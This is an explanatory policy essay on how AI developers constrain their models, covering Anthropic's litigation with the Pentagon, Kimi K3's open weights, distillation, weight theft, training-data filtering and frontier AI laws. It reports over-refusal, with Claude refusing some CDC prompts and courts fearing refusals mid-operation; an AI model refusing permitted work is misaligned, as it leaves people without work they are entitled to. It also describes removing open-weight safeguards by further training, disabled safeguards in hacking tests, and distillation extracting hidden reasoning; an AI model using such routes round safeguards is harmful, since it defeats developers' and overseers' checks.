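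On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that section 3252 concerns covert sabotage by an adversary, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's rhetoric in their posts, and Michael had complained in his four-page risk memo that Anthropic was increasingly hostile in the press. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Its own regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

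The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. However, Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government would probably appeal.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how the statutes differ. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. The majority held that manipulation needs no bad motive, so training Claude to refuse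 certain tasks could count.

| Question | Lin, on section 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, on section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct can be a risk? | An adversary's | Anyone's |
| What conduct counts? | Covert sabotage or subversion | Also manipulating a product, whatever the motive |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | Mainly to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential |
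| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it should have had one beforehand | Yes, it had prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision |
| What happens now? | The wider bans cannot take effect | The Pentagon and its contractors can exclude Claude from defence work |

Henderson thought the majority had read section 4713 too broadly. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she argued that Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She warned that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

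The different statutes explain much of the split, but not why the courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. They disagreed partly because Lin was also reviewing the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's attempt to make contractors drop Anthropic entirely. Those measures look more like punishment than a decision to stop using a product whose terms the customer dislikes does. But the courts also interpreted the Pentagon's reasons for the designations differently.

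Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, preferably with all its judges. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the case was still open that month.

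Two days later, Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays the interview, quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. His account describes a broader refusal than Lin's record, in which Anthropic had offered to drop every restriction except the two bans.

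### Refusals that stay in the model after delivery

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Lin found that it could not. Once Anthropic hands a model over to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, it can't access, alter or shut down that copy, or see what users type. To change how Claude behaves, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before the Pentagon decides whether to use it. The government offered no evidence against this. Its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version.

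If Lin was right, Anthropic's contractual limits were weak even before the dispute. Anthropic owned Claude, but the Pentagon held a working copy, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce the limits or find out whether users had broken them. Asking questions was also risky. One of its executives asked a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's use in an operation, and Michael later cited this as a reason not to trust the company, even though Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use.

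A developer gains more control by training a model to refuse certain requests, because the refusals come with every copy and the customer can't remove them by changing the contract. Such limits worried the D.C. Circuit majority. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system might "fail to engage". The majority noted that Claude's restrictions had already stopped government users from completing some tasks, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

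Lin described one such incident from 2025, in which the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem. Lin did not consider this evidence of bad intent, but intent doesn't matter under the majority's reading of section 4713.

Lin wrote that Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy by technical means, while Katsas wrote that it could. They can both be right if Lin was describing the copies the Pentagon already had and Katsas was thinking about what Anthropic might train into a later one. The Pentagon's tests should catch many unwanted refusals, but a model might still refuse in a situation that nobody thought to test.

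Every large language model has this problem, though. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, and other developers also train their models to refuse requests. The majority's reasoning could therefore apply to almost any model. A company that wants to keep selling to the Pentagon now has a reason to put its limits in the contract rather than the model's training, even though the Pentagon can break a contract term without the company finding out.

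### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. It reportedly accepted use for any lawful purpose but negotiated safeguards, including a condition that its models run only in the cloud. OpenAI probably did accept the "any lawful purpose" clause, since Hegseth's order of 9 January shows that he wanted it in every AI contract.

A cloud-only condition could give OpenAI more practical control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, since the company that hosts a model can filter and monitor its use. How much control OpenAI has depends on who operates the servers and who may read the traffic. The condition would also make it hard to put a model inside a weapon that must work offline. It would do less to prevent surveillance, because analysts can search records using a model hosted in a data centre.

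In July 2026 OpenAI published principles for its military work. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that they rule out mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons systems, and "high-stakes automated decisions". As written, this list is longer than Anthropic's, so it is puzzling that the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's limits and rejected Anthropic's.

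One explanation is that OpenAI's bans go no further than existing law. They would then be compatible with a lawful-use clause but would not cover the legal surveillance that worried Anthropic. The wording of OpenAI's weapons ban may also matter, because it prohibits using the technology "to direct" autonomous weapons and could allow other help with them. Or the Pentagon may have objected more to Anthropic's public criticism than to the limits, which would fit Lin's finding of retaliation.

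OpenAI's limits would be tested if the Pentagon's lawyers considered some use lawful and OpenAI considered it banned. If the Pentagon could go ahead anyway, the limits would mostly restate the law. If OpenAI could stop it, the Pentagon would have granted OpenAI what it refused Anthropic. According to a leaked memo that the government cited in court, Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater", but OpenAI was a competitor taking over Anthropic's customer.

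### How substitutes weakened Anthropic's position

A model's owner can impose terms only if the customer would have trouble replacing the model. Hegseth clearly wanted Claude, but he told Amodei in person that he did not need it. That was somewhat premature. National Law Review notes that Anthropic had been the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks, so replacing Claude there was difficult. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days, until about 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 11 September the Pentagon was still preparing to finish moving its classified work by October.

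The Pentagon therefore depended on Claude for at least half a year after calling its maker a threat. During that time it used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran, according to CNBC reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker. Anthropic could not use this dependence as leverage. It could not shut down the copies already in use, and Trump had threatened it with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the transition. It had also promised to help, so it never tested what a sudden withdrawal of support would do.

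Models were easier to replace than advanced chips. DeepSeek's chief executive expected his chip shortage to last at least three years, while the Pentagon expected to replace Claude in its most sensitive systems in about seven months. Several companies make strong language models, and a customer can switch between them without waiting for a new factory. The materialist prediction applies only to inputs that others can't soon replace, so the Pentagon's refusal to give way is only weak evidence against it. The refusal does show that owning one of the best models isn't enough to make a company hard to replace.

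The government treated Mythos, a later Anthropic model that was especially good at finding flaws in software, differently. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it. Michael called it "a separate national security moment". This suggests that a developer becomes harder to exclude when its model can do something that others can't. But finding software flaws involved neither of Anthropic's bans, so the government did not have to accept the bans to get Mythos.

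Anthropic would have had much more leverage if its competitors had refused the same clause. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, who signed in their personal capacities, and other briefs from technology trade associations, but these did not reduce the supply of models. A joint refusal by developers might have raised antitrust problems, and the Pentagon could still have downloaded an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. The refusal would therefore have denied the Pentagon only the advantage of the developers' models over the best open-weight model.

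### What the refusal cost and what it changed

Anthropic kept its two bans. The government never used the Defense Production Act, so it remains unclear whether it could have forced Anthropic to supply Claude without them. A state that can compel a company may still find it easier to buy from another. A government order could have removed the bans from the terms of use at once, but any refusals trained into Claude would have remained until somebody retrained it.

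By refusing, Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer and risked losing many others. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, but the company told Lin's court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it, worried about the designation, and one partner had already replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The government could therefore put the most pressure on Anthropic through companies that wanted to keep their own federal contracts.

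Lin's rulings took away much of that leverage. The government argued that Anthropic's growth in the spring showed it had suffered no real damage, but Lin pointed out that the growth came after she had blocked the measures. Anthropic says the surviving designation has still cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It could evidently bear the loss, since it raised $81.3 billion in November by selling shares to the public, as Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reported. A smaller developer, or one without a favourable court ruling, might have had to sign. On the legal account, states can use law to coerce owners, but in this dispute Anthropic also used it to resist the government.

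Anthropic did not stop the military from pursuing either use with other models. Nothing in the court record shows that the Pentagon has done so, and OpenAI says its own contracts forbid both. But the Pentagon no longer needs Anthropic's agreement, so whether it pursues them depends on its own decisions, the law and other suppliers' terms. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared being treated as Anthropic was, which may make companies less willing to ask for limits. The publicity may also have made some more willing, since OpenAI publicly set out its bans a few months later. OpenAI also says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI. Such legislation would apply to the Pentagon whichever company's model it used.

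## Kimi K3 and the release of copyable model weights

Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with its copy of Claude, but it knew who had the copy, and a contract covered its use. A developer that publishes its weights gives up most of that control. On 27 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI posted the weights of Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The copying account predicts that a constraint on an ability stops working soon after outsiders get the weights of a model with that ability. Some constraints no longer apply to K3 now that its weights are public, but others still do because somebody has to run the model.

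### What Moonshot released

Moonshot had introduced K3 on its own service eleven days earlier. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (Chen, 2026) reported that the ranking site Arena.ai placed K3 first at building web interfaces, and that Vals AI placed it second overall, behind Anthropic's Fable 5. Artificial Analysis, another evaluator, judged it about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, though both companies already had stronger models.

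*Kimi K3*, a copy of Moonshot's model page posted by the Hugging Face user DD54, gives similar results from Moonshot itself. K3 scored 88.3 on a test of command-line work, just below the 88.8 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but 43.5 on a very hard general exam where Fable 5 scored 53.3. The footnotes show that safeguards lowered some of the American models' scores. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol by about eight points on 80 programming tasks, some of them about security, but GPT-5.6 Sol refused ten of the tasks, or 12.5%, so the refusals could explain the whole difference.

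The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* lets anyone use, alter and sell the model free of charge, with two commercial exceptions. A company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates together have revenue above $20 million a year. Very large products must display the name "Kimi K3". The only safety term is that users must obey the law, so the licence doesn't require hosts to keep safeguards, screen customers or report misuse. Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the licence for the previous generation, K2, had only the naming requirement.

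Moonshot had business reasons for publishing K3's weights. Its first Kimi model was closed and attracted few users, according to Interconnected, a newsletter on technology policy. Moonshot also had too few chips to serve everyone who wanted K3, and had to stop accepting new customers for a time. Publishing the weights let companies with more chips serve the model, and the new licence gave Moonshot a chance to receive a share of their revenue. A shortage of compute can therefore encourage a developer to publish its weights. If American export controls contributed to Moonshot's shortage, they may also have made it more likely to publish K3.

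### Government tests before the weights came out

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government bodies that test AI models, published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before Moonshot released K3's weights. In their tests, K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking but ahead of every earlier open-weight model.

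The ExploitBench test gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), scored 24%. K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The best American models reached that stage for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

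The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. The network had no active defenders, and the testers had built a route through it. The result therefore suggests that K3 can break into small, poorly protected systems once somebody gives it initial access, but it provides little evidence about how K3 would perform against well-defended ones.

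K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. To measure the full ability of the American models, the testers had to switch off their safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. So the gap between what an ordinary customer could get K3 and the American models to do was probably smaller than the scores suggest, and K3 may have been more useful for some tasks.

Neither agency had authority over Moonshot, and the weights came out on schedule. After 27 July nobody, including Moonshot, could withdraw K3. A month earlier, Chen reports, the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models over security concerns. It could do that because Anthropic is an American company and ran the models as a service.

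### Cheap to copy, expensive to run

A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte. An internet connection that carries 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) per second can copy it in about 2.2 hours. Running the model at a useful speed, however, requires enough fast memory beside the processors to hold all the weights, with some room left for the text it is processing. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of this memory and a server with eight of them has 640, so the model needs two servers.

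The same arithmetic for K3 gives:

| | Example model | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Storage per parameter | 1 byte | About half a byte |
| File size | 1 terabyte | 1.56 terabytes |
| Time to copy at 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Eight-chip H100 servers needed to hold it | 2 | 3 |

Memory is the main obstacle because K3 does little computation for its size. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its parameters are divided into groups called experts. K3 has 896 experts and selects 16 for each token (a word or part of a word). Each token uses only 104 billion parameters, less than 4% of the total, but the rest must still be in memory because the next token may need different experts.

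If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, three servers cost $60 an hour, or more than half a million dollars a year. A large company can easily afford that, but few individuals can. Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue-sharing deals with US tech giants* reports that analysts expect few users to run K3 on their own machines. Most will use a hosting company, which spreads the cost of its chips over many customers. On the day of the release, Willison counted seven companies offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written.

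So making another copy of the model costs almost nothing, but generating each answer still costs money. This limits mass use far more than occasional use. UK AISI and CAISI allowed K3 at most 100 million tokens for each attempt on the simulated network, which would cost no more than $1,500 at those prices. Someone who wants to attack one company therefore doesn't need to own any chips.

### Why secret weights favour a few sellers

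A developer pays to train a model once, however many customers it gets. In their 2024 paper *Concentrating Intelligence*, the economist Anton Korinek and the technology policy researcher Jai Vipra found fierce competition among the leading developers, but expected these economies of scale to reduce the number of sellers. Economies of scope have the same effect, because one general model can serve programmers, lawyers and many other groups that would once have bought separate products. Korinek and Vipra also worried that companies owning several stages of production, such as chips, clouds and models, could put rivals at a disadvantage.

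Developers that sell more tokens can charge less because they spread the cost of training over more sales. If training costs F and answering costs c per million tokens, a developer that sells q million tokens has an average cost of F/q + c per million. Suppose, for illustration, that F is $300 million and c is $5. A developer that sells 100 trillion tokens has an average cost of $8 per million, while one that sells 10 trillion has an average cost of $35. The larger developer can charge $10 per million and make a profit, but at that price the smaller one would never recover its training cost.

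This calculation assumes that each developer pays for its own training. A hosting company that downloads the weights avoids that cost, so it can sell at a little over $5 and undercut even the large developer. While the weights are secret, the high cost of training protects a few sellers from competition, and each can set conditions on how customers use its model. Once the weights are public, anyone with chips can enter the market, and a customer who dislikes one host's conditions can switch to another.

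Moonshot uses its licence to try to recover some of the training cost from the hosts. The licence may explain why most hosts charged the same price as Moonshot, though they would also have done so if Moonshot's price was already close to the cost of running the model.

### Theft and distillation

Outsiders can also get weights by stealing them, or get some of a model's abilities through distillation.

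Someone who steals a model's weights gets an exact copy, with all the model's capabilities. Developers have many places to guard, because every data centre that serves a model needs its weights, and many employees and suppliers work with those machines. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, lists 38 distinct ways to attack, from bribing staff to breaking into the building. The best-known loss so far came without any of these attacks, after Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023. Within about a week, somebody had posted them for anyone to download.

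The size of the weights file helps defenders somewhat. If a developer limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to 10 megabits per second, a thief needs more than nine days to copy out 1 terabyte, which gives the developer time to notice. The limit interferes less with the model's answers to customers, which are text and far smaller. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun using such limits.

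Distillation trains a model on a stronger model's answers to many questions or tasks, so it doesn't require copying the stronger model's weights. The most valuable answers include the stronger model's reasoning. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, stresses that much distillation is legitimate. Companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells customers tools for distillation. CNAS calls distillation adversarial when developers tied to a foreign adversary use it to extract abilities from American systems without permission.

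In September 2026, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. If each answer was 2,000 tokens long and cost $25 per million tokens (both numbers are guesses), the answers would have cost about $10 million altogether, which is cheap if it saves several developers months of work.

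American law gives model owners little protection against distillation. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that distillation is not theft of a model, since the distiller never obtains the weights or code and learns only from the model's outputs. It also argues that copyright doesn't help, because distillation can't copy the parts of a model that copyright might protect. In June 2026 Anthropic asked the government for help against Alibaba, but Osmonbekov (2026) reported that export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation. A developer can sue for breach of its terms of service, but a lawsuit is of little use against a company in Beijing that opened its accounts under false names.

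### How much K3 owes to American models

A week after Moonshot introduced K3, a White House official said the company had distilled American models and used banned Nvidia chips. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reported that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. The distillation claim could mean that people at Moonshot collected answers from American models, or that K3 is good because of those answers, and the evidence for the first is much better.

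Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) that it had traced one distillation campaign to Moonshot. It said data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that later requests tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. OpenAI separately said it had stopped an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning and had linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Both companies compete with Moonshot, and neither has released data that would let outsiders check its claims. But they described similar behaviour independently, and Anthropic's evidence is fairly specific.

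According to a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, a person familiar with Moonshot's work said that American safeguards against distillation had slowed the company down, and that it had begun distilling models from Google and Meta. The source is anonymous and was describing the period after K3. Still, the reported slowdown suggests that Moonshot depended at least partly on distillation.

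It is much harder to say how much of K3's ability came from distillation. Moonshot denies that distillation explains its results and credits changes to the model's architecture, which it claims made training about 2.5 times more efficient than for K2. Outsiders cannot properly test either explanation because Moonshot has not disclosed its training data or how it collected them, as Nvidia notes on its page for K3. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) treats K3's weaker results in hacking and mathematics as a possible sign of distillation. This makes some sense for hacking, since American models often refuse such tasks and so give a distiller few examples to learn from. But a model would probably show the same weaknesses if its developer had too little compute to train it on difficult tasks.

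Moonshot's explanation and the White House's are also compatible. A developer can design an efficient architecture and then use another model's answers to refine the model built on it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that distillation matters mostly for refinement, while the first and largest stage of training depends on compute.

Owners of closed models can therefore slow competitors by protecting their models' answers as well as the weights. Z.AI missed its November date for GLM-5.5 partly because of these protections, according to The Business Times' sources. Moonshot's move to Google's and Meta's models shows the limit of this approach. A distiller can use any similar model that remains easy to query, much as the Pentagon could replace Claude.

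### Which constraints survive a copy

Filters, identity checks, usage monitoring and account closures work only on the developer's own service, so none of them affects copies that run elsewhere.

A copy of the model keeps the refusals its developer trained into it, but whoever holds the weights can weaken those refusals with further training, which takes far less compute than the original training. The Pentagon, by contrast, depended on Anthropic to retrain Claude Gov. CAISI tested how well GLM-5.2 resisted prompts designed to get around its safeguards and found it possibly stronger than other Chinese open-weight models. But CAISI added that users who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards however well it does on such tests.

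A developer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. In the 2025 paper *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without texts about topics related to biological weapons. They used a list of terms to flag suspicious documents, then a small AI model to select which of those to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

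The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by methods applied after training, and they did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks. An important weakness is that the filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt, as a search tool might.

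K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as these models, and nobody knows whether a model that large could work out much of what the filter removed. Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking, since a developer can remove specialised texts about viruses but could hardly remove computer code and still sell a programming assistant. Only the developer can filter the data, and only before training. Owning the means of training therefore gives a company its best chance to impose a lasting constraint, and Moonshot has said nothing to suggest that it filtered K3's training data.

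### Four months behind

Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The figure describes general ability. UK AISI has compared open and closed models on hacking in particular and found a larger gap on some tests than on its narrow tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, takes this as evidence that open models can look strong in simple tests but adapt less well to unfamiliar problems. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models.)

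A safeguard that exists only on closed services therefore works for about four months, perhaps somewhat longer for hacking, before people can get the same ability without it. UK AISI draws much the same conclusion and warns that defenders have only a short time to prepare. That delay can help if software companies use it to find and fix flaws before attackers do, but it is of little use against a danger with no quick remedy, such as advice on making a pathogen, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes longer.

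The lag is an average over recent models, so it could change. If distillation explains much of how quickly Chinese developers catch up, better protection against it should lengthen the lag. A lasting chip shortage should also lengthen it.

### Arguments over open weights

Supporters of open models argue that they increase competition. Seven hosts were selling access to K3 on its first day, and their customers could switch hosts without changing models. Open weights also let outside researchers examine a model directly, without asking its developer for access. *Deep Ignorance*, for example, reports work that researchers couldn't have done through a chat window.

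Supporters also value independence. A company that runs its own copy can keep its data private, and no supplier can cut off its access. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable and Mythos when the US government had them withdrawn. K3 lets governments outside the United States use a strong model without depending on the US government's goodwill, though they still need chips to run it.

The main argument for restriction is that publication is irreversible. A company that finds a dangerous ability in a closed model can add a filter the same day. If researchers discover next year that K3 can help with something much worse than breaking into small networks, every existing copy will still have that ability.

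*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, argues that critics should measure an open model's marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds to what people can already do with search engines, existing software and closed models. By that standard, K3's release added some hacking risk, because K3 beat the best earlier open model in both government tests and its safeguards did not block attacks. It added less risk than Anthropic or OpenAI would have added by publishing the weights of their closed models. The standard has a weakness when many developers release models in turn, because each can truthfully say that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last.

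In 2024 a US Commerce Department agency recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not yet restrict them. K3 revived the question of whether to restrict them. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) connects the concern in Washington with the wider adoption of Chinese models abroad. Some critics suspect that American developers oppose open models to protect their profits.

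A ban on American use of K3 would do little to prevent misuse. Criminals would ignore it and foreign hackers would be beyond its reach, while the businesses that obeyed it would mostly have been using the model for ordinary work. A ban could serve other aims, by protecting American developers' revenue and reducing the risk from hidden flaws in a Chinese model. The case for restriction is much stronger before a model's weights are published, when a government can still require tests of the few models that are well ahead of anything already public. That requires authority over the developer, which only China had in K3's case.

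### Hosting sites, contracts and chips

Hugging Face could remove K3, which would inconvenience casual users. Deleting Moonshot's original wouldn't delete reposts under other names, such as DD54's copy of the page. Hugging Face could look for reposts and remove them too, but it couldn't remove files from private disks or from Chinese sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

In September 2026 The Next Web reported that Nvidia had confirmed it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and had promised to leave it open. The purchase would give the best-known site for sharing models to the company that already has most of the market for the chips that run them. Nvidia has little commercial reason to restrict access to the site or the chips, because every host that serves an open model needs chips, and it already lists K3 on its own site for developers. But Nvidia depends on the US government for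 export licences, so the government could put more pressure on it than on an independent Hugging Face.

Hosting companies are a more promising place to intervene, because most people will use K3 through one. They can filter requests and close accounts, as the developer of a closed model can. If the US government wanted to stop American hosts from serving K3, Moonshot's licence would help it. According to Interconnected, Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, thinks courts might treat a plain download as an exchange of information that the government can't prohibit. But Moonshot wants to earn money from K3, so its licence requires large hosts to sign a contract with it. A contract is clearly a transaction, and the Commerce Department can block transactions that involve a foreign adversary. Sanctions on Moonshot would also make such a contract illegal.

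The government may choose not to use these powers. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

Chip controls affect the training of future models more than the use of K3. Running a copy of K3 takes only 24 H100s, so a Chinese company just below the limit in the November 2026 rule on remote access could run about 31 copies abroad. But people familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that losing all its overseas compute could lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more, and that K4 might not appear until the middle of 2027. Moonshot has reportedly cancelled a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia and is looking for capacity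 in Europe.

Beijing may also limit what Chinese developers publish. On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed requiring a licence to export the weights and other core technology of leading models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the draft covers any model that has at least 2 trillion parameters, took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, or ranks among the world's top ten on any of several measures. No Chinese model was thought to have used that much computation, but K3 and three others had passed the parameter threshold. Posting weights online might not count as an export, though the registration form that came with the draft asks about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases.

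ChinaTalk reads the draft mainly as an effort to protect intellectual property and state security, so a licensing office might approve a dangerous model if publishing it would not expose valuable technology, or refuse a harmless one if it would. The draft exempts technology that is already public. If it became law in that form, people could still copy K3, but Moonshot might need the government's permission to publish K4.

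## Laws that apply above a compute or revenue threshold

China's draft rule on exporting models would apply only to the largest ones, and American and European lawmakers have set similar limits. They use a training-compute threshold, which is the amount of computation used in training above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer, and often add a test of the company's revenue or spending. The legislatures that wrote these laws own hardly any AI chips. California can't switch off OpenAI's rented servers, as Microsoft could, or keep chips from Moonshot, as the US government can. But it can enforce its laws through its courts, because developers have offices, bank accounts and customers in the state.

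### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, covers any company that has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it gives extra duties to those with revenue above $500 million a year. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists the other duties. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of model weights, to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at risk. Large developers must also send that office a summary every three months of the risks from models they use internally, which matters because a model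 can do harm before its release.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois also has a similar law, SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office groups all three as closely related state laws on frontier safety that a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would override.

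The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold, 10²⁵ operations. Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, whether above or below the threshold, must document it, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. Above the threshold, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the developer must also test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The European Commission can extend these extra duties to a model below the threshold if its abilities justify it.

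Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would sort developers into three tiers, each with more duties in addition to those of the tier below. Developers in the highest tier would need an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge continuously whether they were controlling catastrophic risk well enough.

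| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue for the main duties | 10²⁵ operations for the systemic-risk duties | 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and again above $5 billion and $10 billion |
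| Main duties | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Safety framework, incident reports | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Model and incident reports; then a framework and yearly audits; then continuous outside assessment |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |
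| Enforcer | State Attorney General | State Attorney General | European Commission | US Attorney General and participating state Attorneys General; Commerce Secretary for emergency orders |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | A bill in committee |

The penalties differ widely. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion a year, one violation of SB 53 would cost at most $1 million, or 0.005% of its revenue, while an EU fine could reach $600 million. A violation of the FRONTIER Act that lasted a year could cost $365 million. SB 53's fine alone would hardly deter a developer that expected a delay to cost more. The law probably works more through publicity, because employees, journalists and prosecutors can use a company's published safety framework against it if the company ignores it.

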